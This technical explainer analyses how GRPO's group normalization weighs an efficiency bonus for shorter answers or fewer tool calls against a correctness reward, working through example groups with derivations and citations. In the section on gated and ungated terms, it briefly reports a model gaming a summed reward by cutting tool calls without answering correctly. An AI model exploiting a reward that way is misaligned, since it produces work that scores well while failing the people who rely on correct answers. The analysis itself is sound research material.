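# Why efficiency bonuses are outweighed by correctness in group-normalized reinforcement learning

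## How group-based training scores an answer, and where a cost term enters

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a checker scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Developers use GRPO mainly where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics, code, or questions with a known answer. Many also want the model to use fewer tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) or make fewer calls to a search engine or code interpreter, so they add a small efficiency bonus to the score for correctness. The strength of that bonus's effect depends heavily on how many answers in the group are correct, which developers do not set directly.

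### One step of GRPO

A *rollout* is one sampled answer or, for a model that uses tools, one whole trajectory of reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A *group* is the set of G rollouts that the model produces for the same prompt. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with G = 64. Two later studies of overlong reasoning used smaller groups, with 16 rollouts per prompt in *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) and 8 in *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

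Each rollout i then receives a reward R_i. In the plainest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 if a verifier finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it does not. GRPO turns the rewards into *advantages*, signed numbers that set how hard training pushes each rollout up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

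Here μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting μ is called *mean-centring*, and dividing by σ is called *standard-deviation division*. Every token of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, A_i. The update raises a token's probability if A_i is positive and lowers it if A_i is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i. A clipping rule limits the size of the steps by dropping a token from the update once its probability has moved far enough from its old value in the direction the advantage favours.

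If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean has been subtracted. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If seven were correct, each would get only +0.38, and the one wrong rollout would get −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which the rollouts nearly all agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this among the method's biases.

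If all eight rewards are equal, the numerator and σ are both zero, so the advantage is 0/0. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, that implementations either add the constant ε or skip the group, and that the group contributes no gradient either way. Some versions divide by G when computing σ and others by G − 1, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on. For eight rollouts, dividing by G − 1 shrinks every advantage by about 6 percent and leaves their ratios unchanged. The numbers above use G.

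GRPO was originally promoted for using less memory than its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an answer will get, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO compares the reward with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. DeepSeek used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, and a year later applied it at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1.

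The 2024 formula is still the default, and later methods have mostly changed the steps around it. According to Shen and colleagues, DAPO (2025) lets probabilities rise further than they may fall, removes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and adds dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. GSPO and SAPO, also from 2025, change the clipping. Among these 2025 methods, only Dr. GRPO changes the advantage, by dropping the division by σ. Two 2026 papers on needless tool use, *$R^2$* (Zhao, Wang and Yang) and *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues), still subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation plus a small constant.

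### Why anyone adds a cost term

Suppose two rollouts in a group are both correct, one after 500 tokens and the other after 7,000. With a 0/1 reward, they have the same advantage, so training does not reward the model for stopping once it has the answer or for skipping an unnecessary search.

That statement needs two qualifications. Training runs cap the length of a rollout, and an answer that hits the cap unfinished scores zero, so the correctness reward does penalize extreme length. The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short wrong one. The Dr. GRPO paper identified this as a bias that can favour longer responses. *OR Else* reports that the corrected objective uses tokens more efficiently, but removing the bias does not create a preference for short answers.

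Chang and colleagues located the sentence where a model's final answer first appears in its reasoning and counted what came afterwards. Across four open models and six mathematics benchmarks, nearly 45 percent of the reasoning followed that point. Most of it was re-checking, which rarely changed the answer. On one benchmark, the smallest model's first complete answer matched its final one 95.78 percent of the time. Some of the extra reasoning also lowered accuracy. Of that model's responses that hit an 8,192-token cap, an average of 23.2 percent across four benchmarks already contained the right answer. The models studied were small (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), and the exact share may not carry over to the frontier systems of late 2026.

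Zhao and colleagues ran a vision-language model many times on each question, with and without the ability to crop and zoom into the image. Questions that clearly benefited from tools made up at most 12.44 percent of any of the seven benchmarks. On HRBench and V\*Bench, the model reliably solved more than 60 percent of the questions with or without tools. These labels are specific to one 8-billion-parameter model, though the questions that benefited were still a minority when the researchers repeated the exercise with another model. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO and a correctness-only reward. Average accuracy rose from 63.31 to 67.98 percent, while average tool calls per question barely changed, from 1.17 to 1.13. On the MMStar benchmark, calls rose from 0.75 to 1.25. This is roughly what one would expect when the reward does not depend on the number of calls.

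Search agents show a similar excess. *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) retrained Search-R1, an agent that learns from a correctness reward, at two sizes. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model made 1.74 searches per question and the 7-billion-parameter model made 3.28. When the larger model was trained with a reward that also depended on the number of searches, it made 0.99 searches per question, and its accuracy fell from 44.9 to 44.4 percent. Yan and colleagues report tool-invocation rates above 80 or 90 percent for many open multimodal agents, and 98 percent for standard GRPO. More calls do not reliably improve accuracy, as the runs without a tool penalty in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) illustrate.

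### The reward with a cost term

The usual remedy is addition. Write c for correctness, which is 0 or 1, and e for the *efficiency term*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for cheaper rollouts. The reward becomes

$$R = c + \lambda e$$

where λ, the *efficiency weight*, is small. With λ = 0.1, a correct and maximally cheap rollout earns 1.1 and a correct but maximally wasteful one earns 1. Liu and colleagues describe the sum of a correctness reward and a length term as the general form in this literature, and Yan and colleagues write the tool-use version the same way.

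Here are four common ways to compute the economy score that goes into e, where L is the length of a rollout in tokens and T is its number of tool calls.

| Shape | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in length | 1 − L/L_cap | With a cap of 8,000: 2,000 tokens score 0.75, 6,000 score 0.25 |
| Yes/no token limit | 1 if L is within the limit, otherwise 0 | With a limit of 4,000: 2,000 tokens score 1, 6,000 score 0 |
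| Relative to the group | (L_longest − L)/(L_longest − L_shortest) | The shortest rollout scores 1 and the longest 0 |
| Inverse in tool calls | 1/(T + 1) | No call scores 1, one call 0.5, three calls 0.25 |

These score functions reward different savings. Under the linear score, cutting a thousand tokens raises the score by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Under 1/(T + 1), which Yan and colleagues use, avoiding the only call raises the score by 0.5, while going from ten calls to nine raises it by less than 0.01. A group-relative score always spreads the rollouts over the full range, even if the longest exceeds the shortest by only ten tokens. Wang and colleagues use a gentler relative score for tools, which compares a rollout's calls with the fewest that any rollout has used to answer the question correctly. If that number is one, a correct rollout with one call scores 1 and a correct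 rollout with three calls scores about 0.71.

The token limit has a mild and a harsh version. LASER, a method that Shen and colleagues describe, adds a bonus for correct answers within a target length, which fits R = c + λe directly. Liu and colleagues instead give zero reward to any answer that exceeds the limit, so a correct answer that is too long scores the same as a wrong one.

### Who can earn it, and whether it adds or subtracts

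We write s for the economy score, whatever its shape. An *ungated* efficiency term sets e = s for every rollout. A *correctness-gated* term sets e = c·s, so a wrong rollout gets no credit for being short.

If the efficiency term is ungated, a model can maximize it by answering immediately, even if the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried adding their tool score to the correctness reward and found that the model raised its reward by calling fewer tools without answering correctly. They then multiplied the two instead, which gates the tool score automatically. Yan and colleagues also gate their score, and they object that under a summed reward, a wrong rollout with no tool calls can get the same total as a correct one with many. With R = c + λe, a wrong rollout scores at most λ and a correct one at least 1, so a tie is possible only if λ is at least 1. At λ = 0.1, the ungated term cannot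 lift a wrong answer above a right one, but it can still rank wrong answers against each other and reward the model for failing quickly.

Papers also differ on whether economy earns a bonus or waste pays a penalty. For an ungated term the choice makes no difference to GRPO. A penalty of λ(1 − s) gives R = c + λs − λ, which is the bonus version minus a constant, and mean-centring removes the constant. For a gated term it makes a small difference. Only correct rollouts pay, so the reward is

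$$R = c\,[1 - \lambda(1 - s)] = (1 - \lambda)\,c + \lambda\,c\,s$$

and correctness is now worth 1 − λ where it was worth 1. Because standard-deviation division cancels any overall scale (ε aside), a gated penalty of weight λ acts like a gated bonus of weight λ/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.1 that is 0.11, hardly a change. For λ = 0.5 it is 1.

Weights that large do occur. Chang and colleagues penalize correct answers for each token after the final answer first appears, by 0.0002 per token in one setting and 0.0005 in another. They measured about 1,400 such tokens in a typical rollout at the start of training, so the typical penalty is 0.28 or 0.7 out of a reward of 1. They penalize only correct answers because a wrong but finished answer would otherwise score below one that ran into the length cap, and training would teach the model never to finish.

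### Three kinds of group

The advantage of a rollout with a cost term is

$$A_i = \frac{(c_i - p) + \lambda\,(e_i - \bar e)}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

where p is the group's *pass rate*, the share of its rollouts that are correct, ē is the mean of the efficiency terms, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the combined reward. The numerator separates neatly into a part for correctness and a part for efficiency. The denominator does not. Both parts share a single divisor, whose size depends on how much c and e vary within that particular group.

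So the same λ can have quite different effects depending on the group. A *mixed* group has at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, an *all-correct* group has only correct rollouts, and an *all-wrong* group has only incorrect ones.

Published accounts seem to disagree about the effect of a small efficiency weight. Yan and colleagues argue that variation in correctness outweighs a mild tool penalty during normalization, so the penalty fails to prevent overuse. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for rewards that include tool-use efficiency. Under both GRPO and PPO, the number of tool calls fell rapidly during training, sometimes while accuracy got worse. The two papers use different weights and tasks, which may partly explain the disagreement. But the same formula could also produce both results if the efficiency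 term's share of the update is small in one kind of group and large in another, so we need to know how large that share is in each of the three kinds of group.

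## Groups with both right and wrong answers

The efficiency signal is weak in mixed groups, but dividing by σ_R is not the cause. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that correctness varies so much that the division makes everything else negligible.

### Splitting the variance

The numerator of the advantage is (c − p) + λ(e − ē), and the variance of the reward is the average of its square:

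$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = p(1-p) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,e)$$

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of correctness. Because c is 0 or 1, c² equals c, so the average of (c − p)² is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when half the group is right and falls to zero when the rollouts are all right or all wrong. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which prompts should get more rollouts.

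The term λ²Var(e) comes from differences in efficiency, and it is tiny because λ is small and is squared. If e lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 0.25, so with λ = 0.1 the term cannot exceed 0.0025.

The covariance is the average of (c − p)(e − ē). It is positive if right answers tend to have a higher efficiency term than wrong ones, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Since this part is proportional to λ rather than λ², it is often much larger than the previous part, up to 0.05 in either direction at λ = 0.1.

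*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proves that the identity holds exactly in every finite group, even if the rewards are not independent. The variances and the covariance only have to use the same rollouts and the same divisor, either G or G − 1.

### Example group A

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four right answers and four wrong ones, with λ = 0.1 and a correctness-gated bonus. The economy score is linear in length, with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The right answers have economy scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the wrong answers get no bonus, whatever their length.

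| Rollout | Tokens | e | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,600 | 0.8 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| Right | 3,200 | 0.6 | 1.06 | +1.02 |
| Right | 4,800 | 0.4 | 1.04 | +0.98 |
| Right | 6,400 | 0.2 | 1.02 | +0.94 |
| Wrong (four of them) | any | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is about the same. The longest right answer uses 6,400 tokens and the shortest uses 1,600, but their advantages differ by only 0.11. The advantages of a right and a wrong answer differ by about 2. Training therefore reinforces the longest right answer almost as strongly as the shortest.

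The three parts of the variance are 0.25 for correctness, 0.000875 for the efficiency term and 0.025 for the covariance, which add up to 0.275875. The last two make up about 9 percent of the total, but that share overstates the influence of efficiency. Every right answer in the group gets some bonus, 0.05 on average, and no wrong answer gets any. The bonus therefore mostly raises the average reward for a right answer from 1 to 1.05, which does not encourage shorter answers.

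To isolate the preference for short answers, let m be the average economy score of the right answers and v the variance of their scores. For a gated bonus, the variance of the reward then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = p(1-p)(1+\lambda m)^2 + \lambda^2 p\,v$$

The first part depends only on whether an answer is right, and in group A it is 0.275625. The second part comes from ranking the right answers against each other, and it is 0.00025. Differences in efficiency among the right answers therefore account for about 0.1 percent of the variance of the advantages.

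That percentage understates the signal, because variance squares the differences and the policy update does not. A gap of 0.11 against a gap of 2 is nearly 6 percent, which better describes one step of training. But this ratio compares only the sizes of the advantages. Kim and colleagues approximate the strength of a group's update by multiplying the total positive advantage by the distance between the gradient directions of the above-average and below-average rollouts. The gradient towards brevity might point in much the same direction for many prompts, while the gradient towards right answers differs from one prompt to the next. If so, the small signal would accumulate faster than its size in a single group suggests, an effect the variance identity does not measure.

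### The derivation in *Act Wisely*

Yan and colleagues use the same identity to argue that summed rewards cannot stop a model from overusing tools. They expand the variance of the summed reward into the three parts above and put the result under the square root in the advantage. A first-order expansion for small λ then gives

$$A_i = \frac{c_i - p}{\sigma_c} + O(\lambda)$$

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the accuracy reward and O(λ) stands for everything that shrinks at least in proportion to λ. Yan and colleagues conclude that the contribution of tool efficiency is limited by the small weight and also "heavily attenuated" by the large variance of the accuracy reward.

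The algebra is correct, but the argument depends on what O(λ) contains, and they don't write that out. Changing λ a little alters the numerator directly, by λ(e − ē). It also alters the denominator, through the covariance. Putting the two changes together gives

$$A_i \approx \frac{c_i - p}{\sigma_c} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_c}\,\bigl(e_i - \bar e_{\text{same}}\bigr)$$

Here ē_same is the average efficiency term of the rollouts with the same outcome (right or wrong) as rollout i. To first order, the efficiency term in a mixed group therefore ranks right answers only against other right answers and, if the term is ungated, wrong answers only against other wrong ones. Any difference in average efficiency between right and wrong answers cancels out.

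For Group A, the approximation reproduces the right answers' advantages in the table. The factor λ/σ_c is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the right answers' efficiencies differ from their average of 0.5 by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The formula therefore adds 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06 to an advantage of 1.

### Does the division weaken the signal?

The formula above divides the efficiency term by σ_c. A 0/1 reward has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so this division at least doubles the term. It exactly doubles the term in evenly split groups, where accuracy varies most. With seven right answers out of eight, σ_c is 0.33 and the term roughly triples. The accuracy reward that Yan and colleagues actually use gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, so it also stays between 0 and 1 and the same bound applies.

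These results do not depend on the approximation. The summed reward lies between 0 and 1 + λ, so its standard deviation σ_R is at most (1 + λ)/2, or 0.55 at λ = 0.1. In group A, the shortest and longest right answers differ by 0.06 in reward and 0.114 in advantage.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the correctness signal and the efficiency bonus by the same factor. Without the division, the right answers in group A would beat the wrong ones by 1.05 on average, and the shortest right answer would beat the longest right answer by 0.06. With it, the gaps are 2.00 and 0.114. Either way, the second gap is 5.7 percent of the first. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying every advantage in a group by the same positive number preserves the advantages' signs, order and ratios, the direction of the group's gradient, and the set of tokens that the clipping rule drops.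 *SocialRL* (2026), which analyses rewards spread over several turns of a conversation, reaches a similar result for very large groups, where standardization rescales the policy gradient without changing its direction.

This reasoning applies within a single group. Each group in a batch has its own divisor, so division changes how much one prompt counts relative to another. Hu and colleagues add that rescaling the advantages shifts the balance between the reward and any separate penalty in the objective for drifting from the starting model. Neither effect weakens efficiency relative to correctness within a mixed group.

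*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence from a small network trained to choose among 50 options, each with three rewards. All three rewards depended on how good the option was, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. With groups of eight, GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, had the same trouble, so the division is unlikely to be the cause. The dominant reward is only loosely analogous to correctness, though, because most of its variance was noise.

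Their translation experiments, which rewarded models for accuracy and readability, gave more mixed results. For one Japanese model, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.70 to 0.86 and lowered the accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.62, while Dr. GRPO ended at 0.73 for readability and 0.67 for accuracy. For a Llama model translating into Chinese, Dr. GRPO lowered the accuracy score slightly more than GRPO, to 0.60 versus 0.62. Dropping the division can change the step size and the weight of each prompt, so differences in both directions are not surprising, and they don't show that division alters the balance within a group.

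### How much of the claim survives

Efficiency has little effect in a mixed group because its weight is small and e varies little among the right answers. If two of the right answers in group A scored 1 and the other two 0, the widest spread possible, the best and worst of them would differ in advantage by only 0.19. Real spreads can be much narrower. Under the same linear score, answers of 2,000 and 2,400 tokens differ by 0.05 in e and 0.005 in reward, which in a group like this is an advantage gap of about 0.01.

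Yan and colleagues are right that, in a mixed group, a mild efficiency term has little influence next to correctness and that this influence vanishes as λ goes to zero. The same would be true of any reward with a vanishing weight, with or without normalization. The efficiency term is "attenuated" only in comparison with an all-correct group, where correctness contributes nothing to the divisor and the same reward difference of 0.06 becomes a far larger advantage.

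Their expansion does not apply to all-correct groups, because it divides by σ_c, which is zero in those groups. This restriction suits their training data reasonably well, since before training they sampled eight rollouts per prompt and kept only prompts with both successes and failures. But some of those prompts may stop producing failures as the model improves, so the derivation does not show that a summed reward must fail over a whole training run. Their ablation does not test this either, because its GRPO baseline has a tool weight of zero and is therefore trained on accuracy alone.

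Yan and colleagues also object that the shared divisor makes the accuracy update inversely proportional to the variance of tool use. In group A, adding the bonus reduces the average gap between right and wrong answers from 2 to 1.999. The divisor is the square root of the summed variances, so a small variance hardly changes it.

Chang and colleagues also find that correctness dominates, but they consider this desirable. They prefer to train on mixed groups, where correctness sets the overall direction and the length penalty adjusts the margin between answers. They see a problem in groups where every answer is correct, because only length varies there. Their penalties are also larger than the bonus in group A, so the effect of efficiency in their mixed groups need not be as small as 0.11 against 2.

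### When right and wrong answers differ in length

Yan and colleagues also object that the balance between accuracy and efficiency depends on the covariance as well as on the chosen weight, λ. Because the covariance changes from task to task, the same λ could have unpredictable effects.

With a gated term the covariance is never negative, since wrong answers earn nothing and right answers earn something or nothing. The lengths of the wrong answers do not enter the reward at all. With an ungated term they do, and the covariance becomes

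$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,e) = p(1-p)\,d$$

where d is the average economy score of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. If wrong answers tend to be longer, d is positive and being right is worth 1 + λd, slightly more than 1. If right answers tend to be longer, d is negative and being right is worth slightly less. The table below keeps the four right answers of group A and varies the wrong ones.

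| Wrong answers | Cov(c, e) | σ_R | Shortest minus longest right answer | Average right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earn no bonus (gated) | +0.125 | 0.525 | 0.114 | 2.00 |
| 7,200 tokens each, ungated | +0.100 | 0.520 | 0.115 | 2.00 |
| 800 tokens each, ungated | −0.100 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 2.00 |

Hu and colleagues describe how, for a fixed centred reward, positive covariance between the components raises the divisor and shrinks the advantages, while negative covariance lowers it and enlarges them. But here the centred rewards change too. When wrong answers are long, the covariance that raises the divisor also widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers, and the two changes nearly cancel. This leaves a small change in the advantage gap among right answers. Since d lies between −1 and 1, being right is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 at λ = 0.1, so the covariance can alter that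 gap by only about a tenth. The objection is stronger at large weights. If λ were 0.9 and d close to −1, being right would be worth little more than being wrong.

Covariance affects answer length far more than it affects these gaps. When the wrong answers in a group are the long ones, a reward for correctness alone already discourages long answers. In the group with 7,200-token wrong answers, the covariance of the economy score with correctness is 0.1, while the bonus contributes λ times the variance of the score, or 0.0065. If training could adjust the probability of each rollout independently, correctness would create about fifteen times as much pressure towards shorter answers as the bonus.

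In the group with 800-token wrong answers, by contrast, training discourages the short wrong guesses, so the average answer gets longer despite the efficiency bonus. Gating does not prevent this, nor should a developer want it to, because the short answers are still the wrong ones.

Ichihara and colleagues give a formula that captures both cases. In a large group, the correlation between one component of the reward and the advantage is

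$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of component k, X_k is the sum of its covariances with the other components, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. They conclude that GRPO favours the components with the highest variance. When components are uncorrelated, this follows, because the formula reduces to σ_k/σ. With correlated components the covariance can take over. The efficiency bonus has a correlation of +0.80 with the advantage when the wrong answers are long and −0.76 when they are short, with the same λ and the same variance of economy scores.

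In the gated group A, the correlation is +0.86, even though the bonus barely distinguishes between right answers. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model has a strong incentive to be brief. For the same reason, the average gated bonus will rise with accuracy during training, even if no answer gets shorter.

### What is known about length and correctness

Much of the evidence suggests that wrong answers are longer than right ones. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), lists this as a common finding. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports it for three sets of mathematics problems. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, the ten best models wrote much longer answers to questions they always got wrong than to questions they always got right.

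The pattern is not universal. *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult questions in Korean, found no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers for most models. Right answers were longer for GPT-5 (an average of 8,807 tokens, against 5,532 for wrong ones) and Qwen3-32B (10,931 against 6,570). The pattern also varies by task. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which examines how models reason about other people's beliefs, found errors concentrated among extremely long answers on the most complex of three benchmarks, and less so on the other two.

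These comparisons pool answers to different questions, whereas the covariance in GRPO is computed over answers to the same question. A model may write longer answers to hard questions and get many of them wrong, even if its longer answers to any one question are no worse than its shorter ones. Mean-centring removes the differences between questions, so the pooled figures cannot show the sign of the covariance within a group.

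The similarly titled *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) provides a more relevant measurement, since it compares each answer's length with the lengths of correct answers to the same question. On questions that the base models solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest for answers about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and dropped for answers that were much shorter or much longer. Length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones. Partly solvable questions produce the mixed groups, so many of these groups probably contain some wrong answers that are too short and others that are too long. The two can offset each other in the covariance, which may then be small even though length matters a good deal.

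Harder problems tend to need longer answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best token budget rose from about 1,000 on the easiest level to about 7,500 on the hardest. With the linear score used in group A, an answer at the best budget would earn a bonus of 0.0875 on the easiest level and 0.006 on the hardest. This difference does not penalize the harder prompt, because GRPO subtracts each group's own mean. Within a hard problem's group, however, short attempts are more likely to fail, so an ungated bonus goes disproportionately to wrong answers. The right answers cluster near the length cap, so their bonuses differ little.

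### When only one answer is right

If a group contains a single right answer, a gated bonus has no effect. The right rollout gets a reward of 1 + λe and the others get 0, so the group has only two reward values. As *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, normalization gives the same advantages for every two-valued reward that favours right answers. In a group of eight, the right answer therefore has an advantage of +2.65 with or without the bonus, whether it took 1,600 tokens or 6,400 (ignoring ε).

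Without division by the standard deviation, the bonus does not cancel. The right answer's advantage would be 0.945 at 1,600 tokens and about 0.893 at 6,400. The shorter answer would be reinforced slightly more, but the group contains no other right answer that would be reinforced less. Yan and colleagues apply the same logic in their method, which compares tool use only among correct rollouts and sets the efficiency advantage to zero if there are fewer than two.

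The bonus can also cancel when a group has two or more right answers. Tool-call scores take few distinct values, and if every right answer made exactly one call, the group again has only two distinct rewards and the bonus cancels. Token counts rarely tie, but a yes/no token limit causes the same problem whenever all the right answers are within it or all exceed it.

In a group with a single right answer, an ungated bonus still separates the wrong answers by length. Suppose the right answer and five of the wrong ones take 4,000 tokens, while the other two wrong answers take 800 and 7,200. The 800-token answer's advantage is about 0.24 higher than the 7,200-token answer's, more than twice the gap between the shortest and longest right answers in group A.

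## Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong

If every rollout in a group is correct, each gets a correctness reward of 1, which cancels when the group mean is subtracted. The remaining differences in reward come only from the efficiency term. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences up to the size that correctness differences have in a mixed group, however small the efficiency weight λ is.

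### How the efficiency weight cancels

In an all-correct group the reward is 1 + λe. Its mean is 1 + λē and its standard deviation is λ·sd(e), where sd(e) is the standard deviation of the efficiency terms. The advantage is therefore

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(e_i - \bar e)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(e) + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{e_i - \bar e}{\mathrm{sd}(e)}$$

The approximation holds as long as λ·sd(e) is far larger than ε. Under that condition λ has no effect on the update.

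Chang and colleagues derive the same result for their penalty. A right answer with L redundant tokens receives a reward of 1 − βL, where β is the penalty per token. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives −β(L − μ_L)/(βσ_L + ε), or roughly −(L − μ_L)/σ_L, where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of L in the group. They conclude that tuning β may have little effect on the strength of the length preference in such groups.

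In the paper's experiments, β still affected accuracy and answer length. After 250 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the run with β = 0.0002 was 4.0 percent more accurate than the run with β = 0.0005, and it shortened answers by 4.4 percent less. This is consistent with the derivation, because β cancels only in all-correct groups. In mixed groups, these penalties are large enough to affect the results.

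### Example group B

Suppose all eight rollouts are right, and their efficiency terms are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each occurring twice. The right answers in group A, the evenly split group, have the same four values. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages of the shortest and longest answers differ by 2.68, about 23 times the difference of 0.114 in group A at λ = 0.1.

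| λ | Gap in group A | Gap in group B | Ratio | Gap in group B if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.68 | 3.4 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.114 | 2.68 | 23 | 2.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 2.68 | 225 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 2.68 | 2,240 | 1.85 |

If a developer cuts λ from 0.1 to 0.01 because answers are getting too short, the efficiency signal shrinks by about 90% in mixed groups but hardly at all in all-correct ones.

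For small λ, the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(e)}$$

where p is the pass rate of the mixed group. With p = 0.5 this gives 22 for λ = 0.1, slightly below the exact figure because it ignores the bonus's own effect on the standard deviation of group A. The ratio grows as sd(e) shrinks, so the magnification is greatest when the right answers are nearly the same length.

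Division by the standard deviation causes the whole disparity. Without it, the advantages of the shortest and longest right answers would differ by 0.06 in both groups. The division makes the squared advantages in any group whose rewards vary add up to G (ignoring ε). Differences in efficiency among the right answers account for about 0.1 percent of that total in group A and all of it in group B.

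The constant ε limits the magnification only when the rewards are almost identical. It halves the efficiency signal when λ·sd(e) equals ε. With λ = 0.1, a score linear in length and a cap of 8,000 tokens, this happens at a standard deviation in length of 8 tokens if ε is 0.0001. If ε is 0.000001, the standard deviation would have to be less than a tenth of a token, which never happens in practice.

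### Penalizing right answers

Half of the right answers in group B have negative advantages, so training lowers their probability. The two longest get −1.34, which is lower than the −1.00 that wrong answers get in group A. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) attributes the negative signs to advantages in a group summing to zero, which forces some correct answers of above-average length below zero. The paper therefore proposes choosing a penalty small enough that a typical good answer keeps a positive advantage. This can still fail when every rollout earns the maximum reward, and the method drops such groups.

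The difference in tool calls can be trivial. If all eight answers are right, and seven used one tool call while the eighth used two, the eighth gets −2.65, the same as a lone wrong answer among seven right ones. This holds for any tool score that rates two calls lower than one.

Rewards of 0 or 1 cannot produce such extreme scaling. In a group of eight such rewards that are not all equal, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it scales every mixed group by a similar amount. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training models to recommend items, proves that this bound disappears when rewards are fractions. If one recommendation matches the choice of a single person out of 40, the division can make that vote count as much as all 40. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with fractional rewards and no length control diverged after about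 850 steps. A different model trained normally with length control, so the result is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, argue that if a reward is the sum of a true value and random error, and the true values in a group are close together, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies mostly error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts, with a learned model scoring the answers. Dropping the division raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. On mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, the division made little difference. Token counts, unlike a learned model's scores, contain no measurement error, but two samples of the same solution may differ by thirty tokens for no reason worth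 learning. In an all-correct group, that difference can determine which sample training reinforces.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the "Normalization-Amplification Problem". They dropped the division because they were concerned that full-sized advantages from all-correct groups divert training from harder problems towards small savings in length. The size of these advantages does not depend on how much length there is to save. It is about the same whether a group's answers range from 500 to 7,000 tokens or from 500 to 510. This weakens the argument that a strong signal is appropriate in all-correct groups because only length is left to improve.

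### One wrong answer among sixteen

A single wrong answer greatly changes the scaling. Suppose a group of sixteen has fifteen right answers, with efficiency terms evenly spaced from 0.2 to 0.8, and one wrong answer that earns nothing. With λ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.255.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest right answer | 1.08 | +0.38 |
| Average right answer | 1.05 | +0.26 |
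| Longest right answer | 1.02 | +0.14 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −3.86 |

The gap between the shortest and longest right answers is 0.24, about twice the gap in group A, because the division multiplies differences in reward by about 4 in this group and only about 2 in group A. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes the same extra weight for groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

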